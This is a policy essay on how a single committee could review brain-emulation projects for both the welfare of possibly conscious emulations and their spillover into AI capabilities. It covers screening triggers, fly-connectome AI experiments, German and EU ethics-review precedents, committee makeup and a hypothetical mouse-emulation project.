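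Removing the body might hide an emulation's suffering rather than prevent it. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who developed inflammation of the brain at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. Her clinicians presumed that she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, she reported that procedures had hurt and frightened her, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. An emulation without a body would have even fewer ways to show distress.

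Sandberg has suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers, according to Gizmodo. A programmer could block a simulated pain signal precisely, without the dosing problems of a real drug. But current models leave out most of the chemistry that real painkillers act on, and it would be hard to tell whether the block had stopped a bad experience or only the reaction to it. Switching off the whole pain pathway would leave the same uncertainty. It could also spoil experiments unrelated to pain, because animals use pain to learn and make decisions.

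Warning signs would be most useful in long runs where the emulation has a body. Birch's examples for insect-like software are tending a wound, avoiding a place where something bad happened, and trading one need off against another. The plan should name the signs in advance, and someone outside the team should watch for them, given what happened when NIAID relied on EcoHealth to interpret EcoHealth's own results. Because an emulation is software, staff can pause a run instantly and examine its exact state, but restoring an earlier saved state would not undo an experience.

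Restricting access would harm the field more. Butlin and Lappas think a team that believed it had built a conscious system should generally not publish the full technical details, and should show sensitive parts only to vetted experts and authorities. In emulation research, groups find errors by running each other's models. Vetted access would preserve some of that checking and might also limit spillover. Other welfare measures, such as Birch's proposal to publish warning signs promptly, could work against spillover controls.

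A mitigation plan also has to cover the end of the run. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of Sandberg's paper, lists when it is appropriate to "kill" or "revive" an emulation among the unsolved questions. For a fly or a mouse, the team could stop the program and keep the file, which costs little and leaves the decision open. The decision would be much harder for a human emulation. According to BioEdge, Sandberg argues that it would be wrong to switch off an emulation if it would be wrong to switch off life support for a person in the same condition. Failed early versions could then become permanent "patients" that need large amounts of computing power and have no realistic prospect of a cure. A committee would have to see a plan and budget for their care before approving the first run.

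## Could spillover into AI capabilities be screened the same way?

Only a small part of the spillover could be screened this way. Under the Category 1 test, reviewers asked whether someone could misuse a project's results "with no, or only minor, modification". Most of what emulation researchers produce, including connectomes, wouldn't make an AI system much better, so it wouldn't meet a similar test for AI. A working account of how brains learn, which nobody has yet, probably would meet it.

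### Translating the test

The 2024 policy dealt with people who might turn a result into a weapon. With capabilities spillover, the user would usually be an AI company acting legally. The spillover is harmful only if faster AI progress is dangerous, and people disagree about whether it is. *Whole brain emulation*, a short profile from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives as one reason for caution that the research could bring forward transformative AI, "which could be very dangerous". Schons, by contrast, hopes engineers will learn from brains. A committee couldn't settle this disagreement grant by grant, so the government would have to decide in advance to review some kinds of transfer before they happen.

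The rest of the test is easier to adapt. A list of research products would replace the list of pathogens. The nine outcomes would become abilities that AI developers want, such as learning from fewer examples, learning continuously without forgetting, or doing the same work with less computing power. The committee would judge whether a developer could get a significant gain with only minor changes.

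| Product | What an AI developer could do with it | Changes needed | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning tools | Collect more brain data | Very large | None directly |
| Connectome | Use it as the wiring of an artificial network | Minor | Small and disputed |
| Neuron models | Replace the simple units in an artificial network | Moderate, because they suit AI chips poorly | None shown so far |
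| Learning rules | Train a network in a new way | Minor, if the rule is simple | Unknown, possibly very large |
| Runnable emulation | Put it to work, or experiment on it to find its algorithms | None to run it, large to learn from it | Almost none for today's fly models |

Connectomes meet half of the test. They need little modification, since anyone can download the male fly's wiring and load it into a program, but the benefit seems small. Scanning tools are further from meeting it, since someone would have to use them to make a map and then find something useful in it.

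Learning rules are the opposite case. Backpropagation, the standard way to train an AI network, takes only a few lines of code. If the brain has an equivalent that works better, a connectome doesn't contain it, but the rule might be just as short, and a developer could try it within days of reading about it.

Today's runnable emulations would be poor workers, but an accurate one that could learn would be an excellent scientific instrument. To find the brain's learning rules, researchers could record every neuron, change one connection and rerun the same minute of activity, none of which is possible in a living brain.

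### The danger of getting halfway

The main argument for reviewing spillover is that an emulation project could do the most damage if it only partly succeeded. One reason to want human emulations is that a powerful one might be safer than an equally powerful AI trained from scratch, since an emulated person would presumably keep human motives. But this benefit requires a nearly complete emulation, because nobody could rely on one that lacked whatever keeps a person kind or sane.

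Useful parts would probably come much earlier than a complete emulation. Researchers will understand some components of the brain long before others, because some cells are easier to reach and some processes are quicker to measure. They may work out how the cortex learns while still having little idea how the hypothalamus, which regulates drives such as hunger, helps make people care about each other. AI companies could then combine the brain's learning method with ordinary machine learning and build a more capable system that had no human motives. If the emulation project stalled at that point, the world would have the extra capability without the safer alternative.

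Emulation researchers may also make their own work harder to separate from AI capabilities work. When they can't measure how part of a brain works, they can train that part of the model until the whole performs well, as some fly projects already do. This training optimizes for performance, so each gap they fill this way could make the model more capable without making it more like the original animal.

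Steven Byrnes supports brain mapping, but in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) he expects that anyone trying to emulate a brain would understand its learning algorithms well enough to build another kind of brain-like AI, and that somebody would build that AI before an emulation. 80,000 Hours cites a related argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought in 2014 that AI loosely based on the brain would be less safe than other kinds.

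The argument is weaker for parts of the brain that don't learn. A human emulation with fixed connections might behave like the original for a minute or so, but it couldn't form a lasting memory or solve a problem that takes an afternoon. Language models can already do a great deal under similar limits.

The historical record doesn't help much in judging the argument. Few ideas have passed from brain research into recent AI, which could be because engineers have little to learn from brains or because neuroscientists haven't yet understood the useful parts. Both explanations fit this record, so a reviewer who waited for a steady rise in transfer might get no warning.

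### Byrnes's case for brain maps

Byrnes theorizes that the cortex and a few other brain regions run large-scale learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem mostly do other things, including generating the innate drives that supply goals for those algorithms. Byrnes hopes scientists will understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, because otherwise engineers could have a powerful learning algorithm and no idea how to give it anything like compassion.

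A connectome would be much more useful for studying the hypothalamus and brainstem than for studying the cortex. In AI terms, a map of the cortex mainly records the values a network ended up with after training, and gives only indirect information about how the training worked. Scientists have also published a huge number of papers on the cortex's structure, so Byrnes thinks another map would add little. The deeper regions contain hundreds of peculiar small circuits, each with a specific job, and researchers have studied few of them closely. Cheap maps would speed up this research, although people would still have to work out what each circuit does.

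Marblestone and Payne make a similar case to policymakers in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that existing cubic-millimetre maps of cortex omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They think mapping those structures could help engineers design better reward functions, the scores that AI systems learn to maximise.

Byrnes's case depends on a theory of the brain that other scientists may reject, and work on flies can't test it directly because flies have no cortex. It is also hard to map only the helpful regions. A map of a whole mouse brain includes the risky ones too, and once the data is public, anyone can study any part of it. This doesn't matter much if Byrnes is right that a cortex map reveals little about learning, but if the theory is wrong, the same project would supply both the brain's drives and its learning algorithm.

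The word "connectome" would be a bad trigger for review. The committee would have to review a map of the hypothalamus, even though the map might make AI safer, but would miss a learning rule that a laboratory discovered from a few hundred cells in a dish.

### Would anyone use an emulation instead of AI?

Running costs make it unlikely that emulating a person would greatly increase AI capabilities, even though an emulation could in principle do any mental work that the original could. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. Storing 16 bytes for each one takes about 2.7 petabytes, which would fill the memory of 34,000 H100s, a common AI chip with 80 gigabytes. At $2 an hour per chip, one emulated person would cost about $68,000 an hour. Estimates from 2026, which allow for possible savings and for the extra data that learning requires, range from $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

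A human expert might charge $200 an hour. The same chips could run about 2,000 copies of a leading AI model if each copy needed 16 chips. Engineers might eventually compress an emulation to make it much cheaper to run, but they can improve ordinary AI at the same time, without having to preserve a particular person.

This is a good reason not to worry much about emulations competing with AI. But it is a weak answer to the argument about halfway success, because an engineer who extracts a learning rule can use it without the rest of the emulation.

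### What has crossed over so far

The clearest attempt to use brain maps to improve AI was MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a programme started by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The programme paid for a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that is still the largest of its kind. The Allen Institute's *Attempting the impossible* traces the work back almost 20 years to the Harvard laboratory of Clay Reid, who moved to the institute in 2012 to map both the wiring and the activity of the same piece of tissue.

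The map contains more than 500 million synapses, and its makers also recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons. The map has been very useful to neuroscientists, but it is hard to name a method in today's leading AI models that came from it. Some of the benefit has gone from AI to neuroscience, since researchers needed AI to trace the neurons and have used the data to test an AI model of mouse vision.

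Earlier history is also mixed. Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision for years, borrowed from studies of the visual cortex. But in 1988 Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning, a way for a program to learn from its own changing predictions. About a decade later, neuroscientists showed that dopamine neurons behave much as the method predicts.

Funders still want more transfer between neuroscience and AI. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI* reports on a workshop that included a panel on advances in both directions. Private investors are interested too. Deutscher's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that a startup hoping to build brain-inspired AI raised $500 million, several times what the world spends each year on brain emulation.

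The best direct evidence comes from experiments that use a fly's wiring in an artificial network. Some compare this network with a shuffled version, in which each neuron keeps its number of connections but gets different partners, to test whether the fly's particular wiring matters. Others compare it with an ordinary AI network, which is closer to what a developer would want to know.

*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) trained one copy of the male fly's connectome to add numbers up to a total of 100 and another to match short descriptions to sequences of events on a fly's legs. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a female fly's connectome to control a virtual fly body. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural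 Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) tested whether the wiring of the fly's visual system helps a network learn which way an edge is moving.

Three other teams worked on image recognition. *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) kept a fly larva's wiring fixed and trained only its inputs and outputs. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026) attached a model of the fly's eye to its connectome. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) designed a network with some general features of fly vision, such as separate pathways for light and dark, without copying the fly's connections.

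| Test | Task | Fly-based network | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Addition | 92.8% correct | 67.9%, shuffled |
| Cho and colleagues | Matching descriptions to events | 61.6% correct | 44.2%, shuffled |
| Jin and colleagues | Walking with sharp turns | 8.3° error | 13.9°, ordinary network; 13.6°, shuffled |
| Dhiman | Direction of motion, after five training steps | 0.516 error | 0.517, shuffled |
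| Yu and colleagues | Small photographs, ten categories | 58% correct | 52%, similar-sized network with a fixed random core |
| Correig-Fraga and colleagues | Telling circles from stars | 64% correct | 70%, freely rewired |
| Li and colleagues | Photographs, 1,000 categories | 66.5% correct | 69.3%, ResNet18, a standard vision network |

The experiments by Cho and colleagues are the strongest evidence that the fly's wiring itself can help. On the language task, the real connectome beat all 20 shuffled versions in one set of runs. But it still got 7% of its sums wrong, while a pocket calculator would get them all right. About 30% of the fly's connections are matched by one running the other way, compared with 0.5% after shuffling. If those two-way connections explain the advantage, a developer could get the idea from one sentence in a paper and use it without the connectome.

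Dhiman's result is weaker contrary evidence than it first appears. The fly's wiring appeared to learn much faster than the shuffled version until Dhiman started both networks from the same random settings, instead of settings already adapted to the fly. That is a serious warning about careless comparisons, but the fair comparison covered only the first five to ten steps of training. The shuffling was also light, with 250,000 swaps that each moved two of the network's 1.5 million connections, so at least two-thirds of the fly's wiring stayed in place.

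Fly brains also solve a problem that programmers don't have, because long nerve fibres take an insect a lot of resources to grow and maintain, while long connections in software take almost none. Correig-Fraga and colleagues found that the connectome beat random versions only when those versions kept the fly's mix of short and long connections. Networks with freely chosen connections did better than the connectome, even after the team removed enough connections to match the fly's total wire length.

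The results for practical AI are modest. Li and colleagues came within three percentage points of ResNet18, a network from 2015, with about a third as many adjustable values, but a closely related version of their network needed about four times as many calculations. ResNet18 reached 83% in Li's tests on the small photographs where the larva's connectome scored 58%. Jin and colleagues' connectome steered better than an ordinary network, but only after they trained it to imitate an ordinary network that could already walk. A separate network of more realistic, pulsing neurons never learned a usable gait.

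Yu and colleagues report a more eye-catching result in chess, where a system built around the larva's connectome solved 91.7% of puzzles and beat a much larger AI model. But the system also used a conventional program to search six moves ahead, and the larger model had no such program. Yu and colleagues didn't test a shuffled connectome either, so it's unclear how much the larva's wiring contributed.

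Frontier AI has meanwhile improved very quickly without brain data. Its developers have relied on more computing power, more text, better training methods and a great deal of engineering. None of the fly experiments suggests that using connectomes would help them.

### Would a review of this field change anything?

AI laboratories openly pursue the same abilities that a spillover review would try to protect, and they spend well over $100 billion a year on research. Reviewing fewer than 500 emulation researchers but not those laboratories could look absurd. A neuroscientist who found a new learning rule in a mouse would have to wait for a committee before publishing it, even though an AI company could publish the same rule without asking anybody.

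A rough calculation supports the objection. If neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, and a $100 million emulation programme represents 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience, the programme would supply 0.03 × 0.07, or about 0.2%, of a year's AI progress. That would bring AI forward by about 18 hours. Even if both guesses were three times too low, it would come only about a week sooner.

The best reply is that average spillover is the wrong measure, because most emulation research might add nothing to AI while one discovery, such as a new learning rule, advanced it by several years. AI companies might find it hard to make that discovery themselves if it depended on measurements of living brains, but if someone else published it, they could adopt it immediately and nobody could withdraw it. Biosecurity reviewers similarly look for a few dangerous experiments among thousands of harmless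 ones.

This reply justifies little more than a quick look at a few projects. It assumes that current AI is missing an important idea, that brains contain it, and that emulation researchers are likely to find it before either ordinary neuroscientists or AI companies do. All three could be true, but the third is doubtful because thousands of ordinary laboratories study how connections between neurons change. The case for review also gets weaker as AI improves without ideas from brains. If AI systems learn to do most research before anyone emulates a mouse, they may find the useful algorithms themselves.

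A broad review would therefore burden neuroscience while delaying AI very little, and it might also slow work on the maps that Byrnes wants. A narrow review would take few resources, especially if it shared staff and paperwork with a welfare review already under way.

### Three triggers worth keeping

The most important trigger would cover projects that aim to discover a general learning rule, or have a non-trivial chance of doing so. "General" has to mean that the rule could train an artificial network on tasks the animal never faced. Otherwise, the trigger would cover even studies of how sea slugs get used to being touched. Under the 2024 guidance, researchers were already supposed to count any result that an experiment was designed to test for, so a team looking for the brain's core algorithm couldn't call its discovery unexpected.

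Unlike virologists, who don't advertise that their work might help terrorists, neuroscientists often present benefits to AI as a reason to fund them. Yu and colleagues, for example, end by hoping to use connectomes "to build increasingly intelligent and capable AI". If stating this aim led to months of review, researchers would soon leave it out of grant applications. The committee would do better to read the methods and check whether the team plans to test its findings on AI tasks. Even then, the trigger would miss rules that AI companies or ordinary neuroscience laboratories discovered, and rules whose discoverers didn't notice that they were useful.

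A second trigger would apply to results. If a method taken from a brain beat the best current AI method on a widely used test, using the same amount of computing, the team would pause and report it before publishing. The comparison has to be with current methods. Li and colleagues beat ResNet18 on chest X-rays by one percentage point with about a third of the calculations, and a trigger that accepted comparisons with older methods would have sent that harmless result to a committee. Even a trigger limited to current methods would miss anything that nobody tested, and it would often come too late. Cho and colleagues worked from a public connectome, so if their network had performed extraordinarily well, anyone else could have rebuilt it.

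The third trigger would cover the release of a runnable model of mammalian brain tissue that changes its own connections as it learns. It should have no minimum size, because if the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, as Byrnes thinks, a model of one cubic millimetre might reveal as much about that method as a model of the whole brain. Today's mouse and human models would pass without review because their connections don't change through learning. The trigger would miss insect models, which might have useful learning rules. It would also miss a paper that described the mechanism clearly enough for a reader to program it without the model itself.

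## Can one committee judge both risks together?

One committee could probably judge both risks. Unlike two separate committees, it would notice when a safeguard against one risk makes the other worse. The closest precedents are European committees that consider several kinds of research harm, but there is little public evidence about how well they work.

Some safeguards for brain emulation work against each other, a problem American biosecurity reviewers rarely had. In biosecurity, better containment makes an accident less likely, leaving details out of a paper makes misuse harder, and neither measure undoes the other. The U.S. government could therefore cover both risks in one mitigation plan when research met both 2024 categories.

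### What should the team publish?

Separate committees for spillover and welfare could make conflicting demands. Suppose an emulated mouse that can learn stops eating and hides in a corner. A committee concerned only with spillover would want the team to keep the model and its learning rule private, while one concerned only with welfare would want outside scientists to see everything, because they might recognise distress that the team had dismissed as a bug.

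A joint committee could require the team to publish a welfare record and withhold the rest of its material. To check on the emulation's welfare, outsiders need to know how long it ran, what it sensed and did, when its pain circuits were active and how the staff responded. An AI developer would learn little from this and would much rather have the code, the learning rule and the trained connection strengths.

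This wouldn't settle every case. To find out whether the mouse was distressed or just had a badly tuned movement circuit, an outsider might have to change settings and rerun the model. The committee would then have to give a few vetted testers access to the model itself, and someone other than the team should choose them.

German ethics committees already have advice on withholding results in the *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, a guide from the DFG, the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences. The options are much like those in an American mitigation plan, but under the guide researchers should weigh any omission against the loss to other scientists, who can no longer reproduce or refute the result. Researchers can also tell readers that they left something out for security reasons, and they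 should publish nothing only as a last resort.

A team with an embarrassing welfare record would have a motive to call the record sensitive. A spillover committee might well accept that claim, since it would have no reason to ask about the mouse's welfare.

### Whole brains and spare parts

One way to lower welfare risk is to emulate less of the brain. A patch of cortex with no brainstem, body or pain pathways is much less likely to feel anything than a whole mouse, at least under Birch's rule about brainstems. But the patch is also more convenient for AI developers, because it runs on less hardware and has clear inputs and outputs. If it learns, an engineer can try it on other tasks without first working out which of a mouse's neurons matter.

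The whole-brain model contains the same cortex, so a skilled AI team that had the file could extract the patch. Building the patch separately saves that work. It also makes wide distribution more likely, because a welfare committee that thought the patch was harmless would not object to its builders giving it away.

If Byrnes is right that the brain's most powerful learning happens mainly in the cortex, the conflict comes partly from the brain's anatomy. The modules that look safest for welfare, because they have no brainstem, would also be the most useful to AI developers.

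The table gives rough rankings for four versions of one project, assuming that the team shares the model with other laboratories.

| Version | Welfare risk | Spillover risk | What the team could study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole mouse brain that learns, in a virtual body | High | High | Behaviour, learning and disease |
| Hypothalamus and brainstem | Uncertain | Low | Drives, arousal and sleep |
| Patch of cortex that learns | Low | High | Learning |
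| Patch of cortex with fixed connections | Low | Low | Responses to sights and sounds |

A welfare committee would see no difference between the last two rows. If the team wants to study vision, it may lose very little by fixing the connections, and a joint committee would ask it to. If the team wants to study learning, fixing them would defeat the purpose, and the joint committee would have to decide whether the knowledge was worth the spillover.

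### One shared model or many private ones

Sharing a finished model can prevent much duplicated work. Suppose ten laboratories each want a mouse emulation, and producing one takes 1,000 badly tuned versions, each run for 24 simulated hours. Working separately, the laboratories would run 240,000 subjective hours in total. If one laboratory did the tuning and shared the result, the total would fall to 24,000, avoiding 216,000 hours of the runs most likely to go badly.

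Open release could quickly cancel the saving. If 100 outsiders each ran ten copies for nine days, they would add 216,000 hours of running time. Virtual flies have already attracted hobbyists, and a virtual mouse would presumably attract more. Some users might intend harm. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes a fictional laboratory, OpenMind, that ends up preparing special editions of its human emulation for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

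Open release also gives every AI developer the model. Keeping it private would not fully prevent spillover either, because ten teams running separate projects would each know how to build one.

Keeping the model at a single facility would help with both risks. Outside scientists could submit experiments, much as astronomers apply for time on a telescope. The facility's staff could count the simulated hours, refuse experiments that activate pain circuits and stop users from copying the connection strengths. But the facility would control who could check its work, and one theft could release the whole model.

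Security measures could themselves harm an emulated person. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* identifies ten ways in which developers could wrong a human emulation while trying to make it safe, including confining it, watching it constantly, deceiving it about whether it is being tested and limiting its abilities. The paper is about giving AI systems safe goals, but a spillover committee might also ask for confinement and limits on ability. Running an emulation without an internet connection probably wouldn't harm a mouse, but it would deprive an emulated person of contact with everyone outside. A committee that looked only at spillover would have no reason to count this as a harm.

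### Three rules for reaching a decision

The committee also needs a rule for combining its judgements. Suppose it scores each risk from 0 to 10 after the team has agreed to every reasonable safeguard, and considers two invented projects:

- Project A emulates a whole mouse with a virtual body and keeps the model on an isolated computer. It scores 8 for welfare and 1 for spillover.
- Project B emulates part of a mouse brain, including some of the brainstem, lets it learn and shares it with other laboratories. It scores 5 for welfare and 6 for spillover.

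Under the first rule, the stricter tier applies, as it did when research met both 2024 categories. A project whose higher score is 7 or more goes to a national body, and one whose higher score is 4 to 6 stays with the committee. Under the second rule, a score of 8 on either risk stops the project. Under the third, the committee adds the two scores and refuses any project with a total of 10 or more.

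| Rule | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter tier wins | National review | Committee review |
| Separate vetoes | Refused | Allowed |
| Risks summed | Allowed, with a total of 9 | Refused, with a total of 11 |

For each project, the veto and the sum lead to opposite decisions. The stricter-tier rule doesn't lead to a final decision, because it determines only who reviews a project. Under the 2024 policy, officials still had to decide afterwards whether the benefits justified the risks.

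Summing the scores catches Project B, which has a moderate problem on both counts. But the committee would be adding hours of possible suffering to days of faster AI progress, and nobody knows how much weight each should get. If the committee gave spillover half as much weight, A would total 8.5 and B would total 8, so both would pass.

Giving each group of specialists a veto avoids having to weigh one risk against the other, but it can produce deadlock. If the welfare specialists reject emulating the whole mouse and the spillover specialists reject emulating the patch of cortex that learns, the team may have no way to study learning. Two vetoes also give both groups equal power, which is hard to justify. On the rough estimate in the previous section, a $100 million emulation programme would bring AI forward by less than a day, so a spillover veto would usually block research for very little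 benefit. DFG and Leopoldina think universal "red lines" are inappropriate for research open to misuse, and prefer committees to judge case by case.

Combining the rules would work better. The higher score would set the level of review, and two middling scores would move a project up a level. The committee would then compare versions of the project that could answer the same scientific question, and drop any version that was worse on one risk and no better on the other. It could do this without an exchange rate between the two risks. Only welfare would have a fixed limit. For spillover, the committee would normally set conditions on what the team could release, and would refuse a project only if the team was likely to discover a powerful general learning rule that it couldn't keep private.

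Under these rules, Project A would have to reduce its welfare risk before starting, perhaps by shortening its runs. Project B would go to the national body, which could let it proceed if the team moved the model to a single host.

### What European reviewers have tried

The European Union has asked about several kinds of harm on one form. Applicants to Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, filled in an ethics self-assessment with questions on animal experiments, personal data, dual use and misuse. *The Limits of Dual Use*, a 2018 essay in Issues in Science and Technology by Tara Mahfoud and three colleagues, reports that the programme funded only civil research and that applicants had to complete an ethics checklist to show that they complied. But applicants can answer each question on a form like this without considering how it affects the others.

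The Human Brain Project, which the EU funded from 2013 to 2023, shows how scientists responded to such requirements. It had about 500 researchers and a budget of roughly €400 million, 4–5% of which went to ethics and society research. In *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue*, an inside account of the project's work on dual use, Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles (2023) found that scientists and managers often associated ethics with approvals and regular reports, which were mostly about complying with the law.

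The ethics team tried to start a broader discussion. In 2017 and 2018 it held workshops for about 20 people at a time in laboratories whose work seemed most likely to raise concerns. The scientists suggested using scenarios like those in science fiction, which resembled their research without referring to it directly. In December 2018 the project set up a dual-use working group with members from every part of the project. The group met for an hour every two months, usually with about 15 people attending, which comes to less than four minutes a year for each of the project's 100-plus laboratories. But the researchers responsible for ethics in each part of the project also wrote a page on the issues every year and discussed it with the ethics team and an independent board.

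The workshops changed how some teams described the possible consequences of their work, but the wider results were mixed. In surveys, teams could predictably answer that their research raised no dual-use issues, because they took the term to mean military use. Some researchers said misuse was very unlikely, and others said anybody could misuse anything. Ulnicane and colleagues accept that success is hard to measure, and they don't describe any experiment that the group stopped or redesigned.

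The Human Brain Project is only a partial precedent for joint review. Its ethics team listed consciousness and dual use as separate topics, and defined worrying research as research that threatens "the peace, health, safety, security and well-being of citizens", which leaves out the well-being of an emulation. But the project's researchers noticed one of the conflicts described above. Many worried that an open research platform would be hard to reconcile with security, since they couldn't control who used it or for what.

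Some people on the project thought "dual use" was the wrong way to think about neuroscience. In their essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Mahfoud and colleagues argued that civil and military research had become too hard to separate, and that rules about a researcher's intentions can't stop someone else from misusing the results. They wanted regulators to look for specific harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and the military, such as a government using brain stimulation to change people's attitudes to a minority. Another example was better facial recognition in video. They thought brain-mapping projects might make this possible, in which case it would be a capabilities spillover as well as a specific harm.

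Others defended the term. In *Limits of Dual Use*, a pair of replies published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, an ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania distinguished two meanings. Before 2001 "dual use" referred to civil and military uses, but after Australian researchers accidentally created a lethal mousepox virus, it came to mean good and harmful uses as well. A peace researcher at the University of Bradford wanted to keep the term for chemical and biological weapons because replacing a familiar phrase would cause confusion. *From Healthcare to Warfare and Reverse* (Ienca et al., 2018) also kept it, and proposed a "neurosecurity" framework of calibrated regulation, ethical guidelines and efforts to raise scientists' awareness.

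The critics have a good point about spillover. "This might improve AI" is too vague to assess, so reviewers should say which ability they expect to improve and what harm could follow. The four areas don't help with welfare risk, because they all concern what people do with the research afterwards. Since the phrase "dual use" led some of the project's scientists to answer the wrong question, a joint committee should probably leave it off its forms. It could instead ask whether the emulation might suffer and what an AI developer could take from the work.

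Germany has the most extensive system of the three. By September 2024 it had at least 122 committees or similar bodies advising more than 300 institutions on research that could be misused, according to the DFG. They can consider any discipline, including computer science. Members of the national committee that supports them tested its list of questions on a study that used AI software of a type normally used to check drugs for toxicity. The software identified thousands of highly toxic molecules within hours. The 2024 US policy would have left a purely computational study like that to voluntary review.

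At 38% of the German institutions, the responsible body is an ethics committee that also handles general research ethics or studies on people and animals. These committees are the closest existing equivalent to a joint committee, because some of them judge both harm to an experiment's subjects and misuse of its results. The University of Mannheim's ethics committee adds two members with relevant expertise when a case involves misuse, and Leipzig's can set up a subcommittee.

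The German committees considered 124 reported cases between 2016 and 2023 and completely rejected nine of them, or 7%, according to idw, a German science news service. This rate does not show whether they rejected the right cases. There were probably more cases than reported, because the figures come from surveys and only 72 of the 142 people DFG approached answered the latest one. Respondents also rated their committees' visibility at below 50% on average, so some researchers may not have known they could ask for advice.

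Even the German system would need new wording to cover emulation welfare. DFG and Leopoldina define its scope as research whose results someone could misuse, but an emulation could suffer without any misuse.

### Who should sit on the committee?

Under the 2026 policy, the U.S. Government requires review committees to have at least five members with life science expertise and encourages institutions to add local residents. The German model rules from DFG and Leopoldina also suggest five members, but from different disciplines, including a lawyer and someone from ethics, philosophy or theology. The German mix suits brain emulation better, but neither set of rules includes a member who could tell whether a learning rule would be valuable to an AI company.

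A joint committee might have seven members: two neuroscientists who build brain models, an animal welfare scientist, a machine learning researcher, a philosopher who knows the main theories of consciousness, a lawyer and a member of the public.

The machine learning researcher would be the hardest to choose. Someone who works for an AI company would be reading the results that the committee might want to keep from AI companies. The U.S. Government suggests non-disclosure agreements for reviewers who see sensitive material, but a learning rule could be short enough for a reviewer to remember after going back to work. An academic who doesn't train large models would be a safer choice, even if they knew less about the latest methods.

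Independence is also a problem among the neuroscientists, because the field is small and many of them collaborate. In its 2024 policy, the U.S. government allowed the department's review body to include non-voting members from other departments. Emulation researchers could likewise explain a project to the committee without voting on it, and the voting neuroscientists could come from neighbouring fields.

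Under the German model, a committee aims for unanimity and otherwise decides by majority, with abstentions counting as votes against. On a joint committee, members might reasonably abstain on questions outside their field. If three of the seven members voted for a project and four abstained, the project would fail even though nobody objected. Members should therefore vote on the two risks separately, and abstentions should not count as votes against. The committee should keep the German rule that lets any member attach a written dissent to the decision.

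It makes little sense for every university to assemble such a group. Germany's 124 reported cases over eight years average about one per committee, which is too few for members to learn from experience. Many German institutions already share committees, including 15 Bavarian universities with a joint ethics committee. The 2024 policy also allowed an institution to use an outside committee, so several American universities could have used the same one.

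Smallpox research offers a precedent on an even smaller scale. The World Health Organization (WHO) has approved only two centres for work on the virus, and one is at the CDC, the US public health agency. A WHO committee reviews all the smallpox research that the CDC proposes each year. The US government's 2024 policy allowed the health department to accept that review in place of its own.

Brain emulation should probably have one shared committee too, with a contact person at each institution who knows the laboratory and can spot projects that need review. The main danger is that a single committee would repeat the same mistake across the field. If most of its members thought that software could never feel anything, every project would pass the welfare review. To reduce this danger, a dissenting member could have the right to request a second opinion from a special working group, similar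 to those the Leopoldina can appoint in Germany for cases that a local committee can't properly assess.

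## What would the review do at each stage of an emulation project?

Reviewers would consider spillover mainly before a team publishes, and welfare mainly before it runs a model. Both risks are high at the end of the project, when the team wants to share a model that others can run. A single review at the funding decision would come years too early to judge either risk.

Suppose that in 2028 a group of universities asks a public funder for $400 million to emulate a mouse. The project, Fieldmouse, is imaginary, as are the scores and limits given for it. The team's ten-year plan is to map the whole brain of one mouse, record neural activity in 25 others, and fit a model to the results. The team will then test the model briefly, run it in a virtual body for ten simulated days at a time, and share it. The funder requires the team to follow the decisions of the shared committee proposed in the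 previous section and, for the riskiest stages, those of a national body.

### How realistic are the stages?

Fieldmouse's budget fits the published estimates. Schons puts the cost of a first mouse connectome at $200–300 million, and of a programme to test whether researchers can infer activity from brain structure at $50–100 million. His optimistic forecast for a mouse emulation is the mid-2030s, and his cautious forecast is 10 to 20 years later.

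Fly research has already gone through versions of most of these stages, from the wiring map to hobbyists running their own copies, though different groups did the work. Mouse researchers have only got as far as fitting models of parts of the brain. According to Schons, no rodent brain model controls a virtual body yet, so the later stages of Fieldmouse are partly guesswork based on flies.

In a real project, recording and scanning would overlap for years. Recording needs living animals, so it can't simply follow scanning. In the plan Schons sketches, researchers film two separate cubic millimetres of each mouse's brain for about ten hours each, then map the same tissue after the animal's death. Doing this with 25 mice gives 25 × 2 × 10 = 500 cubic-millimetre-hours, the top of the range he suggests for a first test. The decisions to publish the data, switch the model on and share it would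 still come in that order.

Fitting a model and running it also overlap, because the team has to run the model to test a setting. The committee could draw the line where the team first joins the parts into a working path from the senses through the brain to action. Before that, the team would be running isolated circuits.

### The six stages

The scores in the table run from 0 to 10, as in the previous section. If either risk scores 7 or more, the national body makes the decision.

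| Stage | Welfare question | Spillover question | Scores (welfare, spillover) | Tier and who decides | Typical condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Could a simpler animal, or part of a mouse brain, answer the question? | Is the team looking for a general learning rule? | 8, 8 (the highest expected later) | Upper: national body | A written plan with stopping points |
| Scanning and data release | None about the emulation, which doesn't exist yet | Do the data show how learning changes connections? | 0, 4 | Lower: shared committee | Publish the map; show the committee any comparison of trained and untrained mice first |
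| Recording and model fitting | Are the circuits still separate? | Has the team found a rule that also works on AI tasks? | 2, 6 | Lower: shared committee | Report such a rule before publishing it |
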